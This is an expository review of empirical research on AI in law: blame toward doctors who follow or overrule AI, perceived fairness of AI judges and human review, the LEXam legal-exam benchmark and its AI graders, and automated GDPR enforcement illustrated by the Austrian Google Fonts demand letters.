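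The radiology experiments support Tobia and colleagues' finding that people blame a doctor more for overruling an AI that was right. Tobia and colleagues find this reassuring because it means the law is unlikely to keep doctors from using helpful tools, but Bernstein worries that radiologists will order scans and follow-up examinations they think unnecessary, just to avoid disagreeing with the AI. Both could happen, because the incentive to follow the AI's advice applies whether the advice is good or bad. Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is wrong when the doctor would have been right, which none of these experiments measured.

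Richard Anderson, the chief executive of the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, still holds something close to the 2019 view. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), he argues that departing from standard care on an AI's advice can expose a doctor to legal risk. He has seen almost no lawsuits over AI so far, so neither side has a record of verdicts to support its view. Anderson may well be right about how a trial would go, because expert witnesses would tell the jury what care is customary.

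In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, was promoting a framework that divides responsibility for harm from clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended. According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, the AMA would hold hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible for harmful errors if they had required the product's use. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

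Developers have so far been able to shift responsibility to others. In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the maker of a heart-screening tool was not held liable because its licence left the final medical decision to doctors. Hospitals generally agree with the American Medical Association that developers and vendors should monitor their systems.

The experiments give the AMA some support, since they show that a doctor can be blamed either for following an AI or for overruling it. They provide little evidence about who else should pay. Tobia and colleagues asked participants only about the doctor, and participants might have answered differently if they could also have blamed the hospital or the software company. Fully shielding doctors from liability would also remove a reason for them to catch the AI's mistakes. The same problem arises in Stremitzer's models when a careless party does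 not pay.

### Fairness before an AI judge

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) also used experiments to test whether people would regard an AI judge as less fair than a human one. People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so a court that seems unfair may lose some authority even if its decisions are good.

Their first experiment, in September 2020, had 1,710 American participants. Each read one of three cases about a man named John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John lost in every version. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, which made 24 versions across the three cases. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his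 words and assessed his credibility and emotions. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so John could see how much each factor had mattered.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 and gave the algorithm 0.466 points less than the human, a difference Chen and his co-authors call the human-AI fairness gap. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points and an interpretable decision by 0.305. The gap was about the same for the camera as for the prison sentence, even though a man could spend ten extra years in prison.

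In the first experiment, a hearing seemed to help less when the judge was an algorithm, but the sample was too small to tell. A second experiment, in March 2021, therefore used only the bail case, with 5,086 participants. The gap between the human judge and the algorithm was 0.578 points. A hearing again raised ratings, by 0.287 points, and an interpretable decision raised them by 0.295. The hearing helped the algorithm too, though apparently somewhat less than it helped the human, and that difference could have been due to chance.

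An AI judge that offered both a hearing and an interpretable decision was rated about as fair as a human judge who offered neither, a result Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". A human judge who holds a hearing and explains the decision is still rated fairer than the AI. But many human decisions come without a hearing, often because hearings are expensive, and an AI might provide one cheaply. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, also studied whether giving reasons makes automated decisions seem fairer, with 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision.

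Chen and colleagues then asked why people prefer human judges. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, thoroughness for 27.3%, the judge's understanding of John's perspective for 12.0%, and John's chance to make his case for 2.0%. If these estimates are right, the gap could shrink or even reverse as people see algorithms perform well. However, the researchers did not vary these beliefs at random, and the calculation relies on strong assumptions that nobody can check. Participants also seem to have doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though the story described it as highly accurate, so evidence of good performance might persuade people less than one would hope.

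### Human review and human-washing

Courts that use AI today mostly use it to advise a human judge, an arrangement the 2022 experiments left out. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues added it in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), which reports two experiments with 7,651 participants in total, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The judge consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. The researchers also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief.

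Human review closed the gap, even when it was minimal. It did so completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), a summary of an earlier version with about 4,800 observations, emphasised a different racial pattern, in which the gap between human and robot courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Subgroup results are often less stable than the main finding, and this one needs to be replicated.

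The main result is that a quick look by a judge makes the public as content as a full human decision would. This may appeal to court administrators, because a quick look costs little. Chen, Hermstrüwer and their co-authors warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human review can make a flawed algorithmic procedure look legitimate. If people cannot tell a careful review from a cursory one, or do not care, public opinion will not push courts to pay for careful reviews.

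Even a sincere reviewer may miss flaws in an AI's advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Reviewing a recommendation is much the same task in a court as in a bank, though the participants were not judges.

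The 2022 article acknowledges that a procedure can seem fair without being fair, and calls this a "fundamental qualification" to the study of perceived fairness. It gives the example of a cynical designer who adds long hearings that never change the outcome, or explanations that are soothing but untrue. The article still argues that perceptions matter, because people are more likely to obey courts they consider fair and because citizens' views of fairness deserve some weight of their own. It does not claim that an AI judge is acceptable whenever the public accepts it, and says that racial bias, for example, could be reason enough to reject one.

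They argue that the actual fairness of algorithms should be compared with that of real human judges, who have biases too. They quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who points out that nobody can reliably test a human judge by presenting the same case twice with only the defendant's race changed. Anyone with access to an algorithm can run that test thousands of times before a court uses it to decide a case.

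## Measuring AI in legal work and law enforcement

### Highlighting and summaries

Public opinion is a poor guide to how well AI does legal work. Stremitzer has studied AI's performance separately, with several groups of co-authors. One of these studies, *Building a better lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), tested whether AI could help 206 law students work through legal complaints, the documents in which plaintiffs set out their claims. Some students had no help. Others received an AI-generated summary of the complaint, a copy with passages highlighted by AI, or both.

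Highlighting cut the time students needed by 30%, with no measured loss of quality. Summaries changed neither speed nor quality. Students with both were faster than those with no help, but slower than those with only highlighting. One possible explanation is that a summary adds reading, and a careful student will still check it against the complaint, whereas highlighting only shows where to look in a text the student has to read anyway.

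When the article appeared in December 2024, consumer language models did not readily offer highlighting, and Nielsen and colleagues urged developers of legal software to add it. The study used older tools, and summaries have probably improved since, so the finding that they don't help may no longer hold. The 30% figure could also differ for practising lawyers, who know better than students which parts of a complaint they can skim.

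### Law exams as a test for language models

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models. It tests what a model can do without a lawyer. The questions come from 340 exams held between 2016 and 2023 in 116 law courses at the University of Zurich. Merane, Hermstrüwer, Ash and Stremitzer were among the co-authors. Hermstrüwer's University of Zurich CV lists the paper as accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference.

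The first version had 4,886 questions in English and German, of which 2,841 were open-ended. The current version has 7,537, with the same number of open-ended questions. Fan and colleagues produced all 4,696 multiple-choice questions from 761 multiple-choice and true/false questions in the original exams. They did this by recombining statements and varying the number of options, so the benchmark covers less law than its size suggests.

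One open-ended question concerns a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France. Under the contract, disputes are to be resolved "either by arbitration in Switzerland or by French courts". B wants to start arbitration against A, and the student must decide whether the Swiss Private International Law Act determines if the clause is valid. The relevant chapter of the Act covers arbitration in Switzerland when at least one party is based abroad. According to the professor's model answer, the Swiss Federal Tribunal counts only the parties to the proceedings. A and B both live in Switzerland, so the Act does not apply. A good answer should also address whether "Switzerland" is specific enough, since the seat of an arbitration is normally a particular place.

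A language model answered that the Act applies, but it cited the wrong article and mostly discussed which country's law governs the clause. The answer scored 0.2 out of 1. Fan and colleagues found that models often answered a related question instead of the one asked, as in this case, and that they also cited laws and court decisions that do not exist.

The example also shows that the model answers to old exams can become outdated. Since 2021 the Act has referred to the parties to the arbitration agreement, who include C, so the professor's conclusion is probably no longer correct. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the law may have affected some of the model answers. A language model could therefore lose points for applying current law.

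Three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B) grade each open-ended answer by comparing it with the professor's, and the lowest grade counts. This is meant to stop a model from favouring its own work. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers an average of 56.7 out of 100, while the other two graders gave them about 45. Taking the lowest grade for each answer lowered the average to 40.

To check the AI graders, three legally trained co-authors independently marked the same 50 answers on a scale from 0 to 10. Any two of these experts differed by almost two points on average. Fan and colleagues then left out one expert at a time and checked whether that expert or the AI graders came closer to the average of the other two. The AI graders were closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert was left out.

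This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts disagreed so much that a grader who gave every answer a 3 would have done about as well as a human expert on this comparison. The AI graders did clearly better than that, so they are probably good enough to rank models. But they reward agreement with the professor's solution and may deduct points for a sound argument that the professor did not think of.

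Among the models available in spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the open-ended questions, with 67.4 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 later reached 70.2. On multiple-choice questions with 16 options, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored about 52%. The newest models in these results date from early 2026, so today's best models would probably score higher.

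Accuracy depends heavily on the number of answer options. In a separate test on questions with five statements each, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.6% right with four options and 35.6% with 32. Five statements can be true or false in exactly 32 combinations, so with 32 options the model has to judge every statement correctly. With four, it can often find the answer by elimination. A model that judges each statement correctly 81% of the time would score about 35% on the 32-option version, if its mistakes were independent.

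Few human scores are available for comparison. On 30 four-option questions about Swiss law, one doctoral-level lawyer got 80% and one bachelor's student got 60%. Fan and colleagues decided against a human comparison on the open-ended questions because students write short answers under time pressure and the AI graders were less reliable on those answers. A score of 70 therefore can't be treated as equivalent to a student's mark of 70.

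Other researchers have used LEXam to test whether models do better when they argue with one another. In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026) turned some of LEXam's multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions and combined them with four other sets. In one arrangement, copies of GPT-5-mini played plaintiff, defendant and judge. Overall, the arguing models did about as well as a single model. They gave a different answer than the single model on between 7.5% and 10% of the questions, and were right in roughly half of those cases.

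Exams leave out much of what lawyers do. An exam question supplies the facts, and LEXam also gives the model the name of the course the question comes from, which is a strong hint about the relevant law. A practising lawyer has to find out what happened, work out what can be proved, and advise whether the case is worth pursuing. Mistakes can also do more harm in practice, since an invented court decision that would lose a few points in an exam could badly damage a client's case if it appeared in a court filing.

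### Checking websites for consent

Software can also look for violations of the law, and privacy law is convenient for trying this because much of the evidence is on public websites. Stremitzer was already interested in the subject, having taught internet privacy and founded a privacy initiative in Austria. He and Bechtold co-wrote *Checking Websites' GDPR Consent Compliance for Marketing Emails* with Kubíček, Merane and colleagues (2022).

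European Union law generally forbids marketing emails unless the recipient has agreed beforehand. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires this consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A pre-ticked box is not enough, nor is a single box covering both the terms of service and the advertising.

Six research assistants with law degrees examined 1,000 websites and tried to register under invented names, using real email addresses. Two of them checked each site, and a third person settled any disagreement. They recorded 21 features, such as whether the form had a separate box for marketing and whether its colours nudged people to agree. They registered successfully at 666 sites, which sent them more than 5,000 emails. A fixed set of rules then turned the records into a list of possible violations.

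Of the 666 sites, 148 (22%) had at least one potential violation. The most common were marketing emails sent without proper consent and emails that lacked an unsubscribe option or legal notice. About 4% of sites passed the user's email address on to third parties, and 2.3% sent users their own passwords in plain text. Kubíček and colleagues call these violations "potential" partly because only a legal proceeding can establish an actual violation and partly because courts have not settled every legal question.

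People did most of this work by hand, but the records could be used to train software. *Automating Website Registration for Studying GDPR Compliance*, a later study by Kubicek, Merane and colleagues without Stremitzer, automated the registrations and used machine learning to look for violations. It started with 660,000 websites. Of the 33,900 that sent emails, 37.2% were potentially non-compliant. The earlier figure also counted sites that never sent an email, so the difference doesn't mean that compliance got worse. The main advance was scale, since no team of research assistants could have registered at so many sites.

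### The Google Fonts letters

An Austrian lawyer used this kind of software to demand money. Many websites display their text in Google Fonts, a free collection of typefaces. A site can store the fonts on its own server or have each visitor's browser fetch them from Google. According to the law firm KPMG Law, fetching them from Google can make pages load faster and saves server capacity, but it also sends the visitor's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection, to Google in the United States.

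In January 2022 a regional court in Munich held that doing this without consent violated the GDPR. It awarded the visitor €100, according to LfD Niedersachsen, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony. That July, Austrian website operators began receiving letters demanding money. EFDPO's *Information event about Google Fonts in Austria* (2022) reports that the letters asked for €100 in damages and €90 in legal costs. All came from one lawyer acting for one client, according to the Austrian Economic Chamber's *Schadenersatzforderung wegen Google Fonts* (2022). By the end of August they had reached several hundred businesses, including pharmacies, doctors and newspapers.

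In automated private enforcement, private parties use software to find legal violations and send demands at very low cost per case. A lawyer who needs an hour to inspect a website and write a letter is unlikely to do it for €190. With software, sending 10,000 letters that each demand €190 would bring in €190,000 even if only one recipient in ten paid. Some recipients will pay even if they think the claim is weak, because legal advice could easily cost more than €190.

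Merane and Stremitzer (2025) measured how websites responded, using data on 1,517,429 sites in 32 European countries over two years. Within three months, the share of Austrian sites that allegedly broke the rule fell by 22.7 percentage points, or nearly half.

Websites might have been dropping the fonts even without the letters, so comparing Austria only with its own past could be misleading. The study therefore uses a difference-in-difference design, which subtracts the change in other countries from the change in Austria. For instance, if the share had fallen by 25 points in Austria and by 2 points elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 23 points. The Munich ruling interpreted a law that applies throughout the EU, so news of the ruling alone should not have made Austria so different from its neighbours.

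The design assumes that, without the letters, Austrian websites would have changed about as much as the others. Clark (2022) reported that November, in *German Google Fonts data-transfer claims spiral out of control*, that thousands of German companies had received similar letters, which makes Germany a doubtful comparison for the later months. Including it would make the effect in Austria look smaller than it was. A fall of this size in three months is hard to explain without the campaign, though the campaign's effect includes the publicity around it, such as the online seminar on the letters that the Economic Chamber held in August 2022.

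Publicity matters because the letters could work in two ways. Specific deterrence is the effect on operators who received a letter and changed their websites to avoid another. General deterrence is the effect on operators who only heard about the letters and changed their sites in case they were next. According to the summary published by Max Planck Law, both mattered, but the summary gives no separate figures. Such figures would be useful because, if general deterrence caused most of the changes, an enforcer could change a whole country's websites with a few letters and some press coverage.

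The summary also suggests that automated enforcement could replace class actions, in which many people with small claims sue together. It could replace them as a deterrent, but it does not compensate the same people. A class action divides the money among many victims, whereas the Austrian letters demanded it for a single client. Other visitors whose IP addresses went to Google got better privacy on their next visit but no money.

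### When enforcement costs almost nothing

Merane and Stremitzer warn that cheap enforcement can lead to too much enforcement of a rule that was hardly enforced before. Suppose a violation does €1 of harm and the law sets damages at €100. If victims pursue one violation in a hundred, a website operator expects to pay €1 per violation, which equals the harm. If software catches every violation, the operator expects to pay €100 per violation and will give up a feature worth €50 that does only €1 of harm. Lawmakers who set penalties when most violations went unpunished may therefore have to lower them.

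Google Fonts is a mild example, because operators can keep the fonts by storing them on their own servers. Copyright may be a more serious one. Copyright holders send millions of automated takedown notices a day for online material. *Privacy and Legal Automation* found evidence that these notices discourage people from a range of online activities, based on a survey and an analysis of 500 blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received them. Max Planck Law lists similar tools in other areas, including drones that spot illegal logging and satellites that detect deforestation. Stricter enforcement might do much more good there, since each violation causes more harm.

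The Austrian campaign did badly once it met resistance. By May 2023 the case had passed to the public prosecutors for economic crime, according to a presentation by the Salzburg lawyer Thiele (2023). An Austrian court later ruled that the campaign was an abuse of rights, in a case where the Economic Chamber supported a business owner from Lower Austria. The ruling could still be appealed when Pressefeuer reported it. In autumn 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice but does not bind it, also opposed the Google Fonts claims, according to Heute's *Google Fonts* (2026). The court had not yet ruled.

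If the court agrees, a large share of Austrian websites will have changed in response to claims that never had a legal basis. The 22.7-point fall would still be real, but it would show how well the threat of a lawsuit works, whether or not the claim is valid. Software makes both kinds of threat cheaper.

An Austrian law in force since 27 September 2026 restricts the letters themselves. It is meant to stop people from making a business out of mass demand letters, according to WKÖ (2026), the federal chamber, which had lobbied for it on behalf of the businesses that receive them. Merane and Stremitzer had expected automated enforcement to push policymakers to adjust the rules. The letters have meanwhile spread to other areas of law, and WKÖ reports that the latest are about background music on Instagram.
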